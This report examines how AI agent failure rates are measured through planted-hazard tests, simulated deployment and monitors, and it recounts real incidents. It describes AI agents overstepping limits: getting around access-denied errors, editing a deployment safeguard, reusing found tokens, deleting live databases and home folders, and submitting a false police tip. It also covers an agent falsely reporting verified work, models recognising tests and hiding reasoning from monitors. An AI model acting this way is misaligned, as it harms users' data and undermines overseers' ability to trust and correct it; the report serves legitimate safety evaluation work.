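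Small changes to the hazard can reverse a model's result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never cancelled when the search counted two matches, but always cancelled when a note said there might be others. The user's wording also matters. In a related set of tasks, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the record shows one item inside. Among 27 earlier agents that reliably acted on true claims, the average deletion rate was 28% with the false claim and 67% without it, presumably because the claim gave the agents something to check.

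#### When the user can undo the mistake

By Zhao and colleagues' standard, an agent with an unresolved doubt may still act if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can be undone. To test this, the researchers gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool whose description said the user could reverse the action at any time, and another that restored the record. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. In a variant where the request first named a different reservation, the rate at which four of them acted rose by 21 to 44 percentage points.

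But the agents rarely told the user about the other match. Of the 12 agents that acted when the search counted two matches, 11 mentioned the second one in at most half of those runs, even though a final message containing a word like "another" was enough to count as a mention. An undo button is of little use to a traveller who doesn't know there was a second reservation. In this experiment, it made agents more likely to act but no more likely to disclose the other match.

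#### A second customer in τ-bench

The same researchers then planted a hazard in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the previous section. Its tool for finding a customer by name and zip code returns only the first match. This had never caused trouble, because no two customers in the released tasks had the same name and zip code. The researchers added a second matching customer to 87 of the retail tasks and tested 13 agents on them.

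When the new customer came first in the database, the agents changed the wrong account or used its payment method in 23% of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. In nearly all conversations, they revealed some of the other customer's data. Two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. When the new customer came second, the agents made no wrong changes. An agent can therefore pass all the original tasks and still have a serious fault that appears only when two records are in a certain order.

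The researchers also used the test to compare fixes. Returning every matching account reduced wrong changes to about 5%, but the agents read both profiles and often leaked details from the wrong one. The best fix was a tool that returned no account until the user supplied a matching street address. With it, agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, about the same as when there was only one customer, and made no wrong changes. This result assumes the customer is truthful and knows the address, and a company would still need to verify who was asking.

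### Stopping at a warning

A hazard can also be a restriction that the agent should respect. In a test from the GPT-6 Astra system card, each run begins just after the agent has met a restriction in a simulated workplace, such as an access-denied error. The agent should stop or continue in a way that respects the restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%, or 17.4% in a later rerun. OpenAI built the test after finishing Astra's training, so Astra cannot have been trained on it.

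These rates don't measure harm. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts. Some users might be pleased if an agent got around a barrier to reach a file they needed, but the same persistence would be more worrying if the barrier protected payroll records.

Sol did much better in a similar test where a second AI model had blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything like it. Sol tried to get around the block in only 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that agents are more likely to obey an explicit prohibition than to stop at an error message. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found stronger evidence for this in its own test of Astra, according to OpenAI's summary. Astra had to solve difficult hacking exercises in a simulation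 with internet access. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access.

Clearer rules may not prevent every failure, because an agent may understand what is allowed and still break the rules. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity indicates it recognises them as transgressive at the time.

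The Institute's results also show how much a test's outcome depends on who designs the hazard. For its own test, OpenAI used hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the software around them. Sol mounted substantial attacks on this target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never attacked it. OpenAI cautioned that the test covered only two planted services and didn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. In the Institute's version, Astra went out of bounds in 12% of runs when the rules didn't mention the boundary.

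### Whether the agent recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which can change how it acts. A model might detect that a company's files are oddly tidy, or that a task seems deliberately impossible, and then act more carefully than it would with a real customer. Tests with planted hazards are especially prone to this problem because the hazard, which the test depends on, may itself look suspicious.

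Testers usually look for signs of awareness in the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found them in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because its awareness was high and Apollo had little time for testing.

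A rough calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose the model recognises the test in a fraction a of its runs and always behaves well in those. The failure rate in the remaining runs is then

measured rate / (1 − a)

If a were one half in the warning test, Astra's 19% would become 38%. That is still well below Sol's measured 64%, so awareness on this scale wouldn't reverse the ranking. Awareness matters more for the bound on a rare failure. If a tester has 300 clean runs but the agent was aware of the test in half of them, only 150 are informative, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%.

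The value of a is uncertain, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was better than earlier models at controlling what appears in that reasoning, so the absence of any remark about testing is less reassuring. Such a remark also does not always prove that awareness changed the result. OpenAI therefore separates "metagaming", reasoning about how the run will be graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. It uses another model to distinguish the two.

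Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured failure rate, because a model that thinks its targets are fake may attack them without concern. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. But the Institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds, so an agent with access to somebody's bank account could not safely act on such a belief.

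One remedy is to build tests from real work. Anthropic uses two tests of destructive behaviour, one in a synthetic environment and one that resamples transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. The transcripts probably give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but the tester has less control over the hazard.

### From a planted hazard to ordinary use

The failure rates in these tests are much higher than a user should expect, because testers choose hazards that provoke failure and sometimes keep adjusting them. OpenAI repeatedly revised one test, in which a message board contains instructions to misbehave, to draw out the behaviour it was looking for. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, but that figure doesn't measure how often it misbehaves in ordinary web browsing.

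To estimate a rate in ordinary use, a tester also has to know how often the hazard occurs. Suppose one cancellation request in 500 has a second matching record, the search reports it only as a count, and the agent cancels without asking 54% of the time. If the user is equally likely to mean either record, half of those cancellations are wrong. The overall rate is

1/500 × 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.054%

or about one request in 1,850. If only one request in 50,000 has a second match, the rate is 100 times lower, although the agent would get the same score in the test.

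Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 search tools as a first step toward finding out how common the hazard they describe is. Of the non-benchmark tools that limit their results, about two in five did not indicate when more records existed. But nearly all of them returned at least ten records, so two matching reservations would normally both appear. Only four tools in the survey clearly returned just the first match, and three of those were in benchmarks. The researchers chose the tools by hand, so the survey can't show how frequent the hazard is, but it suggests that the most dangerous version is uncommon.

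Comparing agents takes far fewer runs with planted hazards than with random sampling. Suppose a second agent cancels without asking only 20% of the time when it sees the count. If every run contains the hazard, a tester needs about 28 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If she draws ordinary requests at random, and one in every 500 contains a hazard, the agents' error rates are 0.054% and 0.02%, and she needs about 50,000 runs of each. OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks, which the next section covers, produced only 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

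She can also find the cause of a failure, because she can change one thing at a time. A random sample might show that an agent sometimes cancels the wrong reservation, but it would rarely contain three versions of the same request, with the second match listed, counted or hidden. Her comparison between agents holds only for the hazard she tested. The two older Codex models, for example, changed places in the ranking on the clean-up test. To work out how many wrong cancellations her customers will suffer, she also needs to know how many of them have two reservations, which she has to find from records of real use.

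## Failure rates estimated from real use

In deployment simulation, a tester replays recorded customer tasks with a new model and simulated tool responses, then counts how often the model misbehaves. Because the tasks come from real use, hazards appear about as often as they do in practice, including hazards the tester didn't anticipate. For example, if one cancellation request in 500 involves two reservations under the same name, about one replayed cancellation in 500 will too.

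### Replaying a recorded task

Suppose an airline has a record of a conversation in which a traveller asked its agent to move her flight, the agent asked which day she wanted, and she answered. The airline wants to know how a new model would have handled the request.

1. The tester picks the task at random from recent records, so common requests turn up more often than rare ones.
2. She keeps the conversation up to the traveller's last message and deletes the rest.
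3. The new model takes the next turn in the harness that customers use. A turn is everything the agent does before it hands control back to the user, which may include many tool calls.
4. Another language model, the tool simulator, makes up a response to each call, so no real reservation changes.
5. A monitor, also a language model, reads the turn and grades any misbehaviour for severity, from 0 to 4 in OpenAI's version for coding agents.

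Williams, Sheahan and colleagues add two steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Before counting anything, they search the simulated turns for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic to check how accurate the forecast was.

Simulating the tools is the hardest part. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to forecast, but a simulator that only guesses at responses is easy to spot. The researchers tried simulating tools on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They showed a judge, again a language model, a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart.

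They then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%. The original run helps most when the new model behaves like the old one, because the simulator can reuse the recorded responses and generate fewer new ones.

### Astra and Sol on the same tasks

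In September 2026, OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks that its employees gave Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI included only tasks that had at least one tool call and whose conversation and files it could recover.

The monitor's scale combines harm with intent. Low grades typically go to behaviour such as overstating confidence or success. Severity 3 is misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Severity 4 applies when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

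| Result | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a severity 1 or 2 flag | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.043% to 0.088% | 0.106% to 0.169% |
| Severity 4 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Serious flags expected in a million such tasks | about 630 | about 1,350 |

If the two models were equally prone to serious flags, a split as uneven as 34 to 73 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The size of Astra's advantage is less certain. OpenAI reports 53% fewer flags, but treating the two counts as independent gives a range of about 30% to 69%. Tasks from the same engineer or project may also resemble each other, which would make all of these intervals too narrow.

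The interval for Astra corresponds to between 430 and 880 serious flags per million such tasks. A programmer who gives Astra 20 of these tasks every working day, or about 5,000 a year, should expect about three serious flags a year. Since the monitor grades only one turn per task, an agent that takes five turns in a conversation has roughly five opportunities to go wrong.

Even with no severity 4 flags, the true rate could be about 1 in 18,000. OpenAI has seen this grade only in false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor.

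### What the serious flags look like

OpenAI describes four cases involving Astra. In one, an employee asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, an employee wanted emergency changes deployed from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception.

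The third task was to add fake users to a test workspace. When Astra was refused access through the normal route, it used an administrative connection to try to write the users directly into the database. In the fourth, Astra set up a helper that ran every hour to fix failing code checks. It gave the helper every available action in its chat, source-control and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. An employee in a hurry might have been pleased with any of these actions, which is partly why such behaviour is hard to remove through training.

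The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has a more destructive example. According to OpenAI, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected. OpenAI's summary describes a destructive clean-up of what was on the machines, although some retellings say Sol deleted the machines themselves.

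This happened during real use inside OpenAI, so it isn't one of Sol's 73 flags. In another case from the same monitoring, Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when Sol knew this was false.

The monitor looks for misalignment in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an action, and an honest mistake may leave nothing to flag. When users reported in July that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux attributed the most common pattern to an "honest mistake" with a folder setting, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Similarly, an agent that misreads 3 June as 4 June and buys the wrong ticket has shown no disregard for the traveller's wishes. Astra's 0.063% therefore leaves out many of the failures its users would care about.

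### Checking the forecast

OpenAI repeated the realism test on the Astra simulation, with Sol as the judge. Sol mistook the simulated turn for the real one 42.6% of the time. That rate would result if Sol identified about 15% of the turns with certainty and guessed at the rest. It may have detected differences in how Astra works, rather than in the tools, because the original turns came from other models.

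A simulation can seem realistic to a judge and still miss what provokes failures. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool errors often lead to misaligned behaviour, and a simulator that returns too few of them would make an agent look safer than it is. Comparing a simulation's forecasts with what happens after release is a better test of its accuracy. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast for chat models was off by a factor of 1.5.

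The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in that test, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. However, it was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, where forecasts matter more.

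Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including a technical mismatch that OpenAI has since fixed. Changes in what users asked for mattered less. Fixing the method also changed the simulation so much that, according to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI could not fairly compare its published chat forecasts for GPT-5.5 with real use.

There is less evidence for coding agents, but it is encouraging. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the misbehaviour rates matched those in its real traffic "just about, within error bars". OpenAI also found that serious misbehaviour increased from GPT-5.5 to Sol by a similar amount in real internal use and in the earlier simulation. Unrealistic features of the simulation that affect two models equally will largely cancel out when the models are compared, so the finding that Astra received about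 half as many flags as Sol is more trustworthy than either model's individual rate.

#### Signs that the model suspects a test

Williams and colleagues checked whether replayed conversations look like tests to a model by asking GPT-5.2 to classify runs as real use or evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from each group of conventional tests.

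The match was worse for Astra, whose reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of that gap may exist because Astra is more inclined to mention tests than the models that produced the original traffic. Measuring how much would require real traffic from Astra.

Test awareness on this scale would hardly change the result. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, its rate in the remaining tasks would be 0.069% instead of 0.063%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's written reasoning showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

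#### A monitor that reads the model's reasoning

OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases but only 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 for Sol and 57 for Astra, and Astra's advantage would shrink from 53% to 30%. The advantage would disappear only if the monitor caught Astra's serious cases at less than half the rate it caught Sol's.

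That seems unlikely for deletions, because OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can usually recognise a highly destructive action without reading the reasoning. It is more plausible for subtle deception, where the action alone may look like an honest error. False alarms would instead make the reported difference smaller than the real one. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 5,000, about 11 flags on each side would be false.

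In its evaluation of Sol, before Astra's release, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

### How one model gets several failure rates

Published rates of serious misbehaviour by Sol vary with what is counted. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, states that in OpenAI's simulation for the GPT-5.6 card, Sol behaved destructively in 0.019% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 0.003%. The Sol figure is about a seventh of the 0.135% given for Sol in the Astra card.

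OpenAI presented the rates for GPT-5.6 in a chart, not in the card's text. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-5.6* says Sol circumvented restrictions in about 0.25% of tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the chart's longest bar as 0.00251, which matches. Sol's overall rate at severity 3 must be at least that high, so it cannot be Vaughan's figure of 0.019%. If that figure is right, it covers destructive actions alone.

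| What counts as a failure | Sol's rate | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive behaviour, according to Vaughan | 0.019% | GPT-5.6 card, July |
| Circumventing restrictions, severity 3 | about 0.25% | GPT-5.6 card, July |
| Any misaligned behaviour at severity 3 or above | 0.135% | Astra card, September |
| Any misaligned behaviour at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | Astra card, September |

The second and third rows look contradictory because one kind of misbehaviour was more common in July than all kinds combined were in September. Between the two cards, OpenAI increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11. Adding categories could not by itself have lowered the total, so the drop must have another cause.

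The July tasks came from employees' use of GPT-5.5 and an unfinished version of Sol, while the September tasks came from several models and had to meet the conditions about tool calls and recoverable files. OpenAI describes its severity levels as only similar to those in earlier cards, so the grading may have changed too. It also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them. The matched comparison supports a fall of about half in serious misbehaviour, whereas comparing Astra's 0.063% directly with the 0.25% from July would suggest a fall of three quarters.

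Small categories also produce unstable ratios. Vaughan's figures imply that Sol was 6.3 times as destructive as GPT-5.5, but in a simulation of 120,000 tasks, the size Williams and colleagues used, 0.003% would be three or four flags, and one or two more would change the ratio substantially.

Confusing tasks with actions can distort an estimate more than any of the problems above. Vaughan argues that a heavy user triggers thousands of agent actions a day, so at 0.019% a destructive event is inevitable within a working week. But the rate in OpenAI's simulation is per task, and a task may contain many actions. At that rate, someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a day has about a 1.9% chance of a destructive event in a five-day week. If the rate applied to each of 2,000 actions a day, the chance would be 85%.

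All of these rates come from OpenAI's own engineers, and the company warns against using them as a direct measure of risk to customers. Its engineers may give an agent wider access than a typical customer would. They are also more likely to notice when it goes too far.

### Irreversible actions in live use

A company can also measure what agents do in live use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the traffic of businesses and developers who connect their own software to the company's Claude models. Claude classified each call and judged that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

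The 0.8% figure measures opportunities for irreversible harm, and customers were presumably supposed to get most of those emails. To estimate how often agents do irreversible harm, Anthropic would also need to know how many of the irreversible actions were mistakes. Multiplying 0.8% by a failure rate from OpenAI's simulation would not work, because the first is a share of tool calls and the second is a share of tasks. Agents may also be more or less careful when an action is irreversible.

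The share of runs with an irreversible action is probably much higher than 0.8%. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 reversible edits in one run, and a travel agent makes 30 calls in another, the last of which buys a non-refundable ticket. One call in 230, or 0.4%, is irreversible, but half of the runs include an irreversible action. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where saved versions make many changes easy to reverse.

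The three shares also don't show how many irreversible actions happened without a human involved, which could be none or nearly all of them. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, so oversight was less common where a mistake may be harder to notice.

Claude could classify only what it saw, so it could not tell whether a financial trade really went through. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. Some customers may also have a person review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying records, but they checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

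The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents' work has changed since. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic estimated the value of the typical task from freelance job postings and found that it rose by about 25% over the period. If people now give agents more valuable work, an irreversible error may do more damage than it did when Anthropic took its sample, even if irreversible actions are no more common.

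### What the records leave out

Some failures look like successes until long after the run has ended. If an agent books a traveller's flight for 4 June instead of 3 June, she may not notice until she reaches the airport, weeks after a monitor has graded the booking. Sol's clean-up of the wrong machines was discovered because the user objected. If the owner of machine 6 had been on holiday, people might have noticed the missing work only later and not connected it with an agent.

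Complaints can help find failures, but many users never complain. If an agent gets 1% of bookings wrong and one affected traveller in four reports it, the complaint rate will be 0.25%. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of failure. In a sample of Claude Code interruptions classified by Anthropic, 32% were to supply missing information or corrections, 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had already received enough help to carry on alone. Counting every interruption as a failure would therefore include some that weren't failures, and it would still miss mistakes that users didn't see.

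An airline with two separate ways of finding failures can estimate how many it missed. Suppose its monitor flags 40 wrong bookings, travellers report 30, and 12 are on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 30 reported bookings, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all wrong bookings, there were about 100, of which 42 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low when the monitor and travellers tend to miss the same failures, such as a wrong but plausible date. The airline could then check a random sample of bookings against what travellers had asked for, which is slow but doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error.

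The records also leave out some users. The chat study by Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. Rare failures are likely to be missing too. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

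For Astra, OpenAI built the model, selected the tasks, ran the tool simulator and graded the results with its own monitor. It has published unflattering results, including Sol's increase over GPT-5.5, but readers have to trust that it would also publish worse ones. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get this evidence, because companies can't usually share private conversations.

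Williams and colleagues tried replacing private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to make a rough check of a chatbot. The researchers did not test whether a public collection would work for agents, whose records would also need to include the files and accounts the agents were working on.

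Companies could make their figures easier to check by committing to a forecast before release and publishing the real rate afterwards. OpenAI nearly did this for GPT-5.4 in chat. It fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they incorporated a change it had made to the simulation after release. OpenAI could now check forecasts for agents too, because it has monitored all of Astra's tool-using traffic for misalignment, including customers' traffic, since that model's release. It could therefore publish a rate for customers beside the one for its own engineers.

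## Reports of agents that caused damage

Few companies publish failure rates for their customers, so most public evidence of severe failures comes from people who lost something and wrote about it. A useful report describes what the user told the agent, what the agent had access to, which action caused the damage, what could have stopped it and how much could be recovered. Such a report can give far more detail about a failure than a rate can, but it often relies on one upset user's account.

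### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, he had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a database command anyway and erased records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Replit hosts the apps its customers build, and the agent could reach the live app's data during development work.

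The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback (restoring an earlier saved version) would not work, but he tried it and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data (the data a live service depends on) and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The details of Lemkin's instructions and the agent's replies, however, come from Lemkin's posts.

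One weekend in April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a database at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). The agent was doing a routine task when it found that some credentials didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a database volume, the storage that holds the database. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent reportedly had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent used an access key it had come across in the company's code, and that it deleted the backups too.

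The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Crane.

He also asked the agent to explain itself, and it produced what he called a written confession, listing the rules it had broken. Anyone with the instructions can check that list, but the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a question. Lemkin's experience with the rollback is also a reason to distrust an agent's description of its own damage. A log of the commands and a list of what the key allowed would be better evidence.

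### Home folders deleted by Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. The next day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder during a clean-up task. He was using Codex in a mode that gave it a lot of autonomy. The agent started a second agent to review its work, and the second agent ran a command to delete the whole folder. Shumer stopped the command partway through.

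The cause was a variable called $HOME, which holds the location of the user's home folder. An agent that needs a temporary folder can point $HOME at one, do its work and then delete whatever $HOME points to. If the new value doesn't carry over to the deletion command, $HOME still points to the real home folder, and the command deletes the user's documents.

OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described this "honest mistake" in the statement Willison reproduces. Sottiaux said it usually happened when users had given Codex full access without turning on automatic review or the sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports "a handful" of cases and says OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare. OpenAI acknowledged that they shouldn't happen even in the unprotected mode and promised a post-mortem.

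Sottiaux gave the same cause in an August follow-up, according to *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it.

This fix suits Shumer's case better than that of Bruno Lemos, a software engineer who lost a production database to the same model a few days later. Vaughan says that Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Integration tests check whether the parts of a program work together, and they often empty a database first so that each test starts from a known state. An agent that runs them on a live database can destroy the data without issuing a command to delete a file, so a check on deletion commands might not have helped Lemos.

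Agents from other companies had already made similar mistakes. In one case, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. According to Claude's diagnosis, quoted in Willison (2025), the command listed three project folders to remove, followed by "~/", which is shorthand for the home folder.

### Work on the wrong copy

In July 2026, a developer using Claude Opus 5 on a personal website lost a live database. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

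The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. To do this, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied that database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of files. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared entirely because they weren't in the old files. The agent then stopped and reported the damage. Backups and other copies made it possible to restore most of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

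The agent ran a comparison, a command that sounds harmless, with one wrong address. It had not misjudged whether deleting live data was acceptable. A confirmation step that checked only for words like "delete" would not have stopped the command.

Two months later, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the developer's account is the only evidence for it. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the agent had instructions to modify only a test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are entries in one folder that lead to another folder. If a test copy contains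 a junction to the live project, a deletion that follows the junction removes the original files, even though the agent appears to be working inside the copy.

Codex deleted about 470 files a second, so a person watching the screen could have saved very little. Shumer interrupted it, but only after it had deleted most of his files.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that someone gave an agent access to a production server, where it wiped a finished season. The loss reportedly left the show unable to air. The report does not establish what the agent's instructions were or which command it ran, so the case is much less useful than the Prisma one for working out a cause.

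In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Cross reports that Claude instead deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

### Harm without a deletion

An agent can also do damage by submitting false information. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described a killing and had a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe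 a suspect.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms. Whoever wrote them had presumably thought about purchases and deletions but not about a false witness statement, which could have sent detectives after the wrong person.

Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam filter, which neither Anthropic nor the police had planned on, limited the harm.

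Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and several others. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It explains most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the police tip very well, because nothing had blocked the model. It had carried out an invented exercise in a place where real people would read the answer.

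Persistence better explains why Anthropic's agents filed real visa applications. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents sent 20 incomplete applications to the US State Department in May and August after their practice environments failed to load. The agents were supposed to fill in forms on an imitation site, but when it was missing they used the real one.

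### Causes the cases share

The table compares the better-documented cases. The fifth column is a judgement about which safeguard would probably have worked, since nobody reran the events with it in place.

| Case | What the agent was told | What it could reach | Damaging action | What could have stopped it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing during a code freeze | The live database | Ran a database command | A separate development database | Rollback restored the data |
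| PocketOS, April 2026 | Do a routine task, with no destructive actions unless approved | A key that could delete production storage | Deleted the database and backups | A key with fewer powers | Data back after two days |
| Shumer's Mac, July 2026 | Clean up files | The whole home folder | Deleted the folder $HOME pointed to | A sandbox | Stopped partway, after most files had gone |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Rework pages and fix database problems | The live database | Named it as a disposable database | A test database, or read-only access | Most data restorable |
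| Police tip, July 2026 | Try tasks on random pages, with no destructive submissions | Live websites | Submitted an invented tip | A block on sending forms | Spam filter caught it |
| Baude's notes, November 2026 | Renumber pages | His course files | Deleted the syllabus and notes | A copy to work on | Dropbox history restored them |

Many of the listed incidents involved confusion between test and real environments. Sometimes the two were not separate, as at Replit, and sometimes a single setting or link joined them, as with the Prisma command and the junction. People can also cause the confusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected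 it to the open internet. An agent's instructions and folder names are therefore poor protection if they are wrong about where it is working.

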